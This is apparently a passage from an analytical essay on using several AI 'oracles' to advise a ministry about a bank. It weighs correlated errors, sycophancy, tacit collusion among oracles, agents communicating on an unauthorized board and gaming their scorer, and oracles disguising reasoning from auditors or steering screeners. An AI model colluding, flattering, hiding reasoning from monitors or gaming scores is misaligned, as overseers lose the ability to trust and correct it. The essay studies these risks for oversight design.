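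Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so counting agreements alone makes accurate models look similar. Their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group.

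The cause of this trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of it. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also had nine models grade other models' written answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If one oracle checks another's work, it is therefore likely to be more lenient when the two make similar mistakes.

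As oracles improve, they can falsely agree less often even if their mistakes become more similar, because they also make fewer mistakes. If two oracles each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they falsely agree on 8.8% of those claims. If improvement halves each error rate to 10% but doubles the correlation to 0.6, false agreement falls to 6.4%. However, each oracle now shares 64% of its errors with the other, up from 44%, so comparing them catches a smaller share of each one's errors.

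### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between two oracles' errors does not determine how often all the oracles on a panel are wrong at once. Suppose three oracles answer four questions and each gets two wrong. Oracle A misses questions 1 and 2, and B misses 1 and 3. If C misses 1 and 4, all three are wrong on question 1. If C misses 2 and 3 instead, at least one oracle is right on every question. In both cases each pair shares exactly one error, so the correlation between any two oracles' errors is zero.

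Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same problem. This happened on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%), compared with about 2% predicted from pairwise correlations. The count is small, but joint failure also exceeded the prediction on harder mathematics problems and on programming tasks. Voting, or any other way of picking one of the 67 answers, could have been right on at most 94.8% of the 330 problems.

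When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions with a list of options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions, every model failed on ten of them, or 12.7%. With a list, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right option, if only by guessing. Advice about a bank comes without a list of options, so the 12.7% figure is probably more relevant to an oracle.

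Still, an owner who compares the models' answers learns more than one who only counts votes. Models that all fail on a mathematics problem may give many different wrong answers, and a comparison would reveal the disagreement. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong about 51 sentence pairs, but they gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of them. An owner would have seen them disagree on the other 22.

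Wrong answers coincided much more often in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026). They gave 15 models 305 four-option questions, and when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right.

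Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's result to shared errors. Weak members also contributed: the lowest-scoring model was right only 57.7% of the time, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. But weak members cannot fully explain the result, because the models averaged about 75%, and 15 independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time.

Even oracles built in different ways can all be wrong for the same reason if they lack the same document. Two of the hardest questions were about an administrative resolution that nobody had attached, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data.

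### Mixing model families

An owner might choose oracles from different model families in the hope of reducing shared error. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They studied how pairs of models judged fixed claims in five datasets, using both the models' yes/no answers and probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

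Pairing models from different families made their errors less alike, but it hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, while false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

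This follows from the false-agreement formula. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%, because the product of their error rates adds four percentage points regardless of the correlation. If the more varied pair is also slightly less accurate, with each model accepting 21% of false claims, false agreement rises to 8.7%. Something similar happened in the full comparison, where two families had only one model each and those models were less accurate than average.

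Probes had less false agreement than the models' own answers, 9.1% against 13.3%, after the researchers adjusted both to give the answer "true" equally often. This improvement also came almost entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than in either comparison. An owner would learn more by testing the pair itself on questions with known answers than by checking which companies made the models.

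Chen also found that variety among models helps only under certain conditions. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and found that, on a harder set of questions, a majority vote scored ten percentage points lower on average than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, however, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

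### A consistency check without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, which the ministry won't have for the questions it most wants to ask. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They give each model a claim and its complement, worded so that exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must have made an error, which is clear even to someone who knows no arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their rate of false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

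In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks like a consistent answer. If both models do this on the same pair, their answers look exactly like agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no test using only these yes/no answers can guarantee a higher minimum number of shared errors unless it assumes something about which claims are true.

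On four datasets, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the false agreement in the models' own answers, but mainly because the models answered "yes" too often. After correction for this, it accounted for 30% to 78%. On three of those datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% were.

The ministry could use the same method by asking each oracle, in separate sessions, whether the bank will survive until April and whether it will fail before then. The questions need careful wording, because the guarantee holds only if exactly one of the two claims must be true. The check is also weakest against the best oracles, because an oracle that never contradicts itself gets an error-rate floor of zero, however often it is wrong. An oracle that steers its reader with a consistent story would pass every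 time.

### Pooling isolated answers and letting models deliberate

Combining answers sometimes helps a little. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, studied a different kind of oracle, one that decides whether an event happened so that a betting market can pay out. Three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered 1,189 yes/no questions from the exchange Kalshi. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten articles, and none saw the others' answers.

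A vote among three models, weighted by each one's stated confidence, was right on 83.43% of the questions, compared with 82.42% for the best single model, a difference of about 12 questions. If the models' errors had been unrelated, a simple majority would have been right on about 91%, but the correlations between their errors ran from 0.529 to 0.689. One cause was that the models all read the same articles. None of those articles mentioned the actor Glen Powell, so all three models wrongly answered no when asked whether he would host *Saturday Night Live*.

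Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. The models were right 88.34% of the time when all three agreed, but the majority was right only 57.82% of the time when they split two to one. Unanimous answers with above-median confidence were right 97.87% of the time and covered 47% of the questions. Kota suggests accepting those answers automatically and sending the remaining questions to people. Disagreement is thus a good reason to investigate, although unanimous answers were still wrong more than one time in ten before filtering by confidence.

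In a second arrangement, the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before voting. Accuracy fell to 76.11%, below that of any single model. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers, though the figures do not support that explanation very well. Models changed only 88 answers during the discussion, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two, while the second arrangement got about 87 fewer questions right than the first. Most of that gap must have existed in the first round, before the models saw each other's reasoning. When all three models agreed in that round, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% in the arrangement without discussion.

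Kota's experiment therefore gives little evidence that deliberation does harm and none that it helps. For oracles, the focal-point argument is a separate reason to keep answers isolated.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The errors in all these studies were honest mistakes. Students forgot a case in geometry, models lacked information about a court ruling or chose the same wrong option, and nobody had given them a reason to mislead the person asking. Correlations between such errors therefore neither prove nor rule out shared manipulation. Two oracles might make different mistakes about bank accounts and still both tell the ministry what it hopes to hear. It is also possible for oracles to misread an accounting rule in the same way without having any common interest in what the ministry does next.

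The measured rates are also averages over questions that researchers chose, whereas a manipulative oracle has some choice over which falsehood to tell. If two oracles accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both will accept about 5 in every 1,000. If one oracle could predict those five and told only them, comparing the two oracles' answers would never catch it.

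## Whether separate oracles would settle on the same manipulation

Separately built oracles could give the ministry the same misleading answer about the bank for several reasons. Similar training might have taught them the same habit. Each might work out what the others would say and match it. Or they might have found a way to communicate without the owner's knowledge. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

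### The same pleasing answer

Shared habits require no coordination, because training on human approval can push each model separately toward the pleasing answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured this slant in a study of 1,500 people making decisions such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. The researchers then sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model leaned toward the user about as much as their chatbot did, and they saw no increase over time. An owner who buys oracles from several companies should therefore expect many of them to lean the same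 way, toward whatever the questioner seems to want.

Human advisers also flatter people, but apparently less than AI systems do. According to the literature review in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), AI systems approve of what users have done more often than people do, even when the behavior was unsafe or unethical.

Researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy in models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation, which is human ratings. It follows three forms of sycophancy through the stages of training: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. If ratings are the cause, the ministry could look for an oracle trained on different people's ratings, or on none. If models already pick up sycophancy from the text they learn to imitate, changing the raters would not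 remove it.

A shared slant may also do less harm than it seems. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot's advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push them apart. Even a version told to be more sycophantic did not push them apart. Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions. A deputy minister might also discount the flattery. But a mechanism that accepts any answer on which all the oracles agree would treat the flattery as confirmed.

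Because the slant depends on the questioner, the ministry can test for it. It could put the question to each oracle twice in separate sessions, once as an official who hopes the bank is sound and once as an official who suspects it isn't. If an oracle's estimate of the probability of a run depends on which official is asking, something other than the bank's accounts is influencing the answer. The test can detect a slant that all the oracles share, which comparing their answers to a single version of the question would not reveal.

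### How alike open-ended answers are

Models may share ideas about what to write, as well as a habit of pleasing the questioner. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

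In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison makes resemblance too easy to find, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. Even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some resemblance remains beyond what a shared request produces. How much is unclear, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

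Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85%, so two of those picked at random would have about a 72% chance of both mentioning a river. Time was one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 they tried.

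If one false story about a bank stood out as much as the river does, two dishonest oracles would often both tell it without coordinating. No one has measured whether any lies of this kind stand out that way. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. The ministry could therefore word its question differently for each oracle, but this might also make honest answers harder to compare.

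### Yudkowsky's argument that oracles would cooperate

More capable oracles might match each other's answers on purpose. Yudkowsky argued in a 2022 online exchange that people should expect this from systems much smarter than they are. If twenty such systems could all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they would not need to exchange messages to do so. Each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough.

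He thinks people are left out of this arrangement because they cannot model the systems well enough to make a similar conditional bargain. If they could, they would not need several AIs to watch each other, because they could bargain with one AI or build one they knew would cooperate with them.

The argument holds even if the systems want different things. One might want more computing power and another might want a particular forecast to come true. As long as their goals are not exact opposites, there is usually some outcome that both prefer to being caught or switched off. But the argument assumes that each system wants something. An oracle like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, which fits a body of data and has no preference about what happens next, has nothing to gain from the bargain.

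Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't explain how the systems would choose a particular lie. Even if twenty oracles all try to cooperate, they still have to pick the same wrong probability for the bank run, which is hard according to the focal-point argument. He would answer that a good enough model of the other oracles solves that problem too. So the dispute is partly about how well a system can predict others it has never interacted with.

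### Drexler's twelve conditions

Yudkowsky was replying to Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapted in 2025, argues that collusion among question-answering systems is fragile and that the systems' owners can make it more fragile. It lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it.

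| | Easier collusion | Harder collusion | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems | Many systems | Each additional system is one more that might not go along |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | One honest oracle can spoil the lie only if its dissent is enough to stop it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Similar systems can predict each other and want the same result |
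| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Isolated systems cannot agree on a story |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions, little to observe | Without a history, systems cannot build trust or punish an honest member |
| Knowledge | Every system knows these circumstances | Systems lack that shared knowledge | An oracle that doesn't know who else is answering cannot tell what they expect of it |

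Drexler added that ordinary engineering favors the third column. An owner who wants good answers will ask several different systems anyway, have others criticize the results, and use a fixed version of each model that starts every question with no memory of the last. The ministry could do all this at little extra cost.

The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose each of five dishonest oracles has a 60% chance of choosing the most obvious lie, independently of the rest. The chance that all five choose it is 8%, but the chance that a majority does is 68%. With nine oracles, the first figure falls to 1% and the second rises to 73%. Adding oracles makes this lie less likely to succeed if the ministry acts only on unanimous answers, as in Bostrom's mechanism, but more likely to succeed if the ministry follows the majority.

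Tan and colleagues observed a similar effect in a quiz game. The rules forbade copies of a language model from sharing answers, but the copies could all write to a common wiki. Averaged over five models, the copies used a forbidden answer in 17% of opportunities with two players and 56% with 128. A copy needed only one partner, so more players made success more likely. Isolated oracles have no shared wiki, but the result shows that large numbers are no protection when only some of them need to collude.

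Some of Drexler's other conditions are hard to meet with current models. Developers train most of them on much of the same text, so their histories are not very different. Drexler agreed that for some purposes an owner should count copies of one model as a single source. The last condition may become harder to meet as oracles improve, because a very capable system could infer from a question's wording that other oracles are answering it too.

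### The demand for a proof

Yudkowsky's reply did not persuade Drexler. Drexler said he had claimed only that some arrangements of systems resist collusion, so a critic would have to show that none do, not just describe one that fails. He wanted something close to a theorem because belief in inevitable collusion had led people to dismiss promising approaches.

Yudkowsky accepted that some possible group of twenty superintelligences would include one that betrayed the others, because nearly any coherent mind is possible. In his view, what matters is which minds developers can produce with present training methods, and he saw no way to use those methods to produce such a group. He also accepted that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could do anything decisive before someone built stronger ones. Drexler thought the weaker systems could,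 by helping with engineering and planning that would leave the world better defended.

Drexler is right about the logic of his claim, but knowing that a safe arrangement exists isn't enough for the ministry. It has to know whether its own oracles meet the conditions, and several of these concern facts it cannot easily observe, such as the oracles' goals and what they know about each other. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect systems that have goals and model each other well to cooperate, but it doesn't establish that every oracle will be such a system.

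davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, takes a position between the two. The writer, who uses that name online and went on to write the Safeguarded AI program thesis for the British research agency ARIA, answers a question about collusion in the discussion below the proposal. He finds Drexler convincing that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks that this takes careful design and large ensembles. In an unconstrained game between two players, he agrees with Yudkowsky that the probability of collusion approaches 1 as the systems become more capable.

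He would also give AI systems less to collude about. In part of his proposal, they only suggest where a conventional program should look for a mathematical proof. A bad suggestion slows the search but cannot make a false result pass the check. The ministry could use this to ask whether a set of accounts adds up, but probably not to ask whether depositors will panic.

### Experiments on matching without messages

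Several research groups have tested whether language models can arrive at the same answer without communicating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a flower or a positive number. Some were only asked to name one, while others were told they would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one. The table gives the share of pairs whose answers matched.

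| Pair | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models were doing more than repeating their usual answers. They named the number 1 5.8% of the time when they had no incentive, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match a partner. Their written reasoning often discussed what the other player would expect. In the two-oracle game above, where only the liar was penalized for a mismatch, a lie needed a 90% chance of being matched. Neither 52% nor the 72% for copies would have been enough, though copies would have fallen short by much less.

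These experiments give fairly good support to Drexler's condition about diversity. Pairs of different models matched less often than pairs of copies, and pairs that gave similar answers without an incentive also matched more often when they had one. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested all 276 pairs of 23 models in four games and likewise found more cooperation between models that represent information similarly. In Tan and colleagues' game, two models from different developers independently chose the same page title about 5% of the time, while copies of one model matched each other 30% of the time and copies of the other 64%.

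His condition about knowledge has less support. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an identical copy, the rate of matching rose by less than two percentage points. Hiding the other oracles' identities from an oracle may therefore achieve little if it already knows that it has to match someone.

There is little sign yet that greater capability makes tacit cooperation easier, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests it should. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models coordination questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. The models did as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious choice depended more on culture. Letting models reason for longer did not help, and sometimes a model reasoned at length and then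 chose the first option on the list. Tan and colleagues also found that collusion did not increase with capability across 14 models. These systems are much less capable than the ones Yudkowsky had in mind, so the results provide little evidence about his conclusion, but they count against assuming a steady trend toward it.

Oracles that can coordinate also won't necessarily do so against their owner's wishes. In Tan and colleagues' game, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the rule against sharing answers. Without the rule, they settled on a single page title and used shared answers in 55% of their opportunities. Other models often broke the rule. With 16 copies playing, Gemma 3 27B did so in 73% of its opportunities. An owner therefore cannot assume that a model skilled at finding focal points will use them to manipulate, or that a well-behaved model lacks the skill.

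All these experiments used harmless words, numbers or quiz answers, and the researchers supplied the goal. No experiment described here tested whether isolated models trying to mislead a reader would each come up with the same lie.

### A channel the owner does not know about

The focal-point argument assumes that the oracles cannot talk to each other, and the owner may be wrong about that. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents did so over one week in July 2026.

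This is weaker evidence about oracles than it may appear. Unlike oracles in the strict sense, the agents had tools, worked for a long time on each task and could write to a system that other agents could read. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* also points out that developers train such agents to cooperate on coding tasks too large for one agent, so it is unsurprising that they tend to work together. The agents also tried hard to fool the program that scored them, but they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as a manipulative oracle would.

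The incident is more relevant to how the owner isolates the oracles. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but did not succeed. A ministry could make a similar mistake even with oracles that have no tools. An official could carry a message between them by pasting one oracle's answer into a question for another. The ministry can guard against this by recording everything each oracle receives and checking it for text from another oracle.

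### Setting oracles against each other

An owner may try to block all these routes by giving the oracles opposing rewards. The best-known version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person or a weaker AI judges the argument, and only the winner earns a reward. Its designers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

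Debate could also help against a misleading arrangement of true statements, which comparing answers cannot catch. If one oracle writes the alarming page about the bank and mentions the bank's ample capital last, its opponent has a reason to bring up the capital first.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge who could not read it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When the judge was a weaker language model, the figures were 76% and 48%. A larger 2024 Google DeepMind study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results otherwise. The ministry would often know less than its oracles, so debate may help it.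 However, Khan and colleagues always assigned one debater to the right answer, so their experiment did not test whether two models would collude on a wrong one.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* applies the same idea to forecasts. Each oracle's reward is its own score for accuracy minus the other's. To see what this achieves, take the quadratic score from the newspaper example, where *p* is the forecast and *f* the actual probability of a run. The expected score can be rewritten as

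1 − 2(p − f)² − 2f(1 − f).

The middle term penalizes inaccuracy. The last term penalizes uncertainty about the event and is zero when *f* is 0 or 1. A single oracle can therefore raise its score by making the run more predictable, which is why it would announce that a run is certain. With two oracles, the last term is the same for both, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and neither oracle gains by making the run more predictable.

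Hudson's guarantee covers oracles that forecast the result of each action the reader might take. The ministry would ask both oracles for the chance that the bank fails if the ministry guarantees the deposits, if it forces a merger and if it does nothing. It would then choose an action and score only the forecasts for that action. If both oracles have the same information, an honest oracle's expected score is never lower than its rival's, whichever action the ministry chooses and whatever the rival forecasts. An oracle therefore gains nothing by steering the ministry toward the action whose result is easiest to predict.

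The guarantee does not cover forecasts that directly change the event. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two oracles' forecasts, and both say 90%, which is accurate once published. If one oracle says 0% instead, the average falls to 45% and the actual chance of a run falls to about 41%. The lying oracle's forecast is then off by about 41 points and its rival's by about 49, so the lying oracle gets the better score. Subtracting the scores removes the reward for making the event more predictable, but each oracle can still gain by moving the event away from its rival's forecast.

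### Opponents who want the same outcome

Opposed rewards have a more general weakness, because an oracle may care about something besides its reward. *Collusion is a major concern* defines collusion as coordination that bypasses payoffs meant to set agents against each other, and calls it probably the most principled reason to doubt schemes of this kind. Two oracles with very different goals can collude in this sense if the same outcome serves both.

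Suppose the ministry will create a permanent crisis office, which would consult both oracles every day, if both raise a false alarm about the bank. Oracle A values daily consultation at 3 and oracle B, for unrelated reasons, values it at 2. If only one oracle raises the alarm, the other exposes it and takes 1 point from it, and the ministry creates no office.

| | B raises the alarm | B tells the truth |
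|---|---|---|
| A raises the alarm | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A loses 1, B gets 1 |
| A tells the truth | A gets 1, B loses 1 | Both get 0 |

The points the ministry hands out always sum to zero, but the oracles' total gains do not. If A expects B to raise the alarm, A gets 3 by raising it too and 1 by not raising it. B in the same position gets 2 or 1, so both raising the alarm is an equilibrium. Both telling the truth is also an equilibrium, but both oracles prefer the one in which they mislead the ministry. Yudkowsky described this situation, and it is why he thought that only exactly opposite goals would reliably give an AI a reason to betray its partner. He did not believe that present training methods could produce two AIs with such goals.

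Even systems that compete for the same prize can benefit from avoiding conflict. Aharon and colleagues had models play a game in which two players divided a set of discs. Each player wanted as many discs as possible, but both incurred a penalty for every disc whose owner they disagreed about. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, performed about as well as a strategy designed to be cooperative.

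The ministry can still break up the alliance in the example without making the oracles' goals exact opposites. If it raises the reward for exposing a lie from 1 to 2.5, B prefers exposing A to sharing in the office, so A has no reason to raise the alarm. The reward has to exceed only the smaller of the two gains, because one defector is enough. This gives some support to davidad's preference for large ensembles. If each oracle has an independent 30% chance of valuing the false alarm at less than the reward, the chance that at least one does is 51% with two oracles and 97% with ten.

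That calculation also assumes that the oracles' goals are independent, but similar training could give them similar goals, just as it gives them similar habits. The ministry doesn't know how much each oracle stands to gain, which grows with the importance of the decisions the ministry hands over. As in the two-oracle game, the ministry also needs some independent check to tell whether a lone objector is right.

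## Screening answers through gatekeepers and committees

To find out whether a lone objector is right, someone has to read the disputed answer and judge it on its merits. A ministry with only one oracle needs that judgment for every answer. In the bank example, the analyst who serves as gatekeeper makes that judgment.

A single gatekeeper who is tired, flattered or mistaken has nobody to correct them, so the ministry might appoint a screening committee instead. Under a "*k* of *n*" rule, an answer passes if at least *k* of the committee's *n* members approve it. An oracle then has to get a manipulation past *k* members, while *n* − *k* + 1 members can block any answer. If all three members of a committee must approve, a manipulation has to get past all three, but one member who owns shares in the bank can block a true warning. If two approvals are enough, a manipulation has to get past only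 two members, but blocking a true warning also takes two.

The members can be people, AI models or a mixture. A model is cheap to run and can read every answer from the same starting state, so an alarming answer doesn't affect how it reads the next one. But an oracle that has learned how one copy of a model reacts can predict how every copy will react. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, so Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes. People's mistakes overlap too, though somewhat less.

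### Every screener is also a reader

Screeners have to read an answer to judge it, so it can influence them whatever they decide. Suppose the analyst reads that the bank will fail, finds the reasoning weak and stops the answer from reaching the deputy minister. The analyst may still move their own savings and warn a brother, who warns his colleagues. If the oracle's objective was a run on the bank, a rejected answer could start one, and a committee of three would expose three people to the answer instead of one.

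The ministry can reduce this exposure by having the three members read in turn, each seeing only what the previous members have approved. If each independently catches 70% of manipulative answers, such an answer reaches an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 members instead of three. If approval must be unanimous, the verdict is the same as if all three had read the answer at once, because one rejection blocks it. However, the members shouldn't know their place in the order, because someone who knows that two colleagues have already approved a page may barely look at it.

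### Three screeners and a blind spot

Suppose one answer in 100 is manipulative. Each of three screeners catches 70% of the manipulative answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the honest ones, and all three must approve an answer before it passes. If their errors are independent, a manipulative answer passes with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, and an honest one with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 7,217 honest ones and three manipulative ones pass. Manipulative answers make up about 0.04% of those that pass, down from 1% without screening.

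Now suppose that a fifth of manipulations are invisible to all three screeners, perhaps because they all learned to read a bank's accounts the same way. Each screener must then catch 87.5% of the rest to keep its average catch rate at 70%. Of the 100 manipulative answers, the 20 invisible ones all pass, and fewer than one of the other 80 does. The share rises to about 0.28%, more than seven times as high, even though each screener catches as many manipulations as before.

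If the oracle uses only the blind spot, all 100 manipulative answers pass and make up about 1.4% of the approved answers, compared with 1% without screening. The share rises because the committee rejects about 2,700 honest answers. The 1.4% figure assumes that every screener approves every answer in the blind spot, as they might if the oracle wrote those answers to please them. If each screener instead rejected 10% of them by mistake, as they do with honest answers, the share would be exactly 1%, the same as without screening.

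The table gives the same calculation for other voting rules. In every row, wrongful rejections of honest answers are independent of one another. The last three columns give the share of passing answers that are manipulative.

| Approvals needed | Honest answers passed | Misses unrelated | A fifth invisible to all | Oracle uses only the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 90% | 0.34% | 0.34% | 1.11% |
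| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 0.66% | 0.47% | 1.00% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.22% | 0.24% | 1.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.04% | 0.28% | 1.37% |

Requiring unanimous approval is by far the best rule if the members' misses are unrelated. With the shared blind spot, requiring only two approvals out of three lets through a third more honest answers, and a slightly smaller share of the answers that pass are manipulative. Unanimity still stops about three more manipulations per 10,000 answers, but it also stops about 2,400 more honest answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one manipulation can do. It may well be worthwhile for a decision that could bring down a bank, but it probably isn't for routine questions.

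Adding more screeners of the same kind doesn't help. With nine of them and a unanimity rule, only 39% of honest answers pass, and the manipulative share rises from 0.28% to 0.52%. If the ministry instead replaces one of the three screeners with someone who catches only 40% of manipulations, but catches those in the blind spot as often as any others, the share falls from 0.28% to 0.18%. The ministry should therefore care less about each candidate's average detection rate than about what the present members all miss. It can estimate this by giving the present members planted answers that it knows to be misleading.

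The arithmetic also assumes that a rejection is final. An official in a hurry might send a rejected page to a fresh committee, and then to another. If misses are unrelated, a manipulation with a 2.7% chance of passing one committee has about a 24% chance of passing at least one of ten.

### Putting another AI in between

The ministry could instead have another AI, an interpreter, rewrite each answer so that no person ever reads the oracle's own words. This could help because a manipulation can depend entirely on wording and order. For example, the oracle's page about the bank mentioned its ample capital last, and an interpreter that moved this fact to the start would undo the effect of that placement.

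In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that a separate interpreter AI would add security. An interpreter has to understand an answer to restate it faithfully. If the oracle knows far more than people do, a system that can understand its answers must also be very capable, so the ministry would have the same worries about the interpreter as about the oracle. The interpreter would also have the final say over what the deputy minister reads. If the ministry did have a system that was capable enough and trustworthy, it could ask that system about the bank instead of the oracle.

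A weaker interpreter avoids some of these worries but tends to keep the oracle's emphasis, because it has no other way of knowing what matters. It is more useful when the ministry fixes the form of the answer in advance. A simple program could then print each bank's capital, deposits and late filings in the same order, without comment. This would stop the oracle from choosing the order and wording, but the ministry would also lose the explanation, which may have been why it asked.

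A related safeguard, an auditor, instead examines how the oracle reached an answer. Suppose the oracle has to record every step of its reasoning. The record would be far too long for a person to read, so separate software summarizes it and answers questions about it. If that software is simple, the oracle may be able to reason in a way that the summary presents as an ordinary study of a bank. If the software is capable enough to detect this, the ministry has to trust the reports of a second powerful system, which might even cooperate with the oracle.

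The choice is less stark than that, because disguising a line of reasoning should take work. The planning would appear somewhere in a complete record, and it would use computing time. The ministry can measure that time without understanding the reasoning, and the oracle cannot change the measurement by persuasion. But an unusually long time does not prove that there was a disguise, because hard questions also take longer. Using several auditors that work in different ways would make a disguise harder to maintain because, as with screeners, they would be less likely to share a blind spot.

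Simple auditors also do better with narrow questions. Software with no understanding of banking could check whether the oracle had looked up the bank's capital before it wrote the opening paragraph about late filings. The result wouldn't prove manipulation, but it would give a human screener something specific to ask about.

### How well people judge an AI's answers

The 70% catch rate in the example was an assumption. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judge answers from a model they know to be fallible, and it is not encouraging for screeners without expertise.

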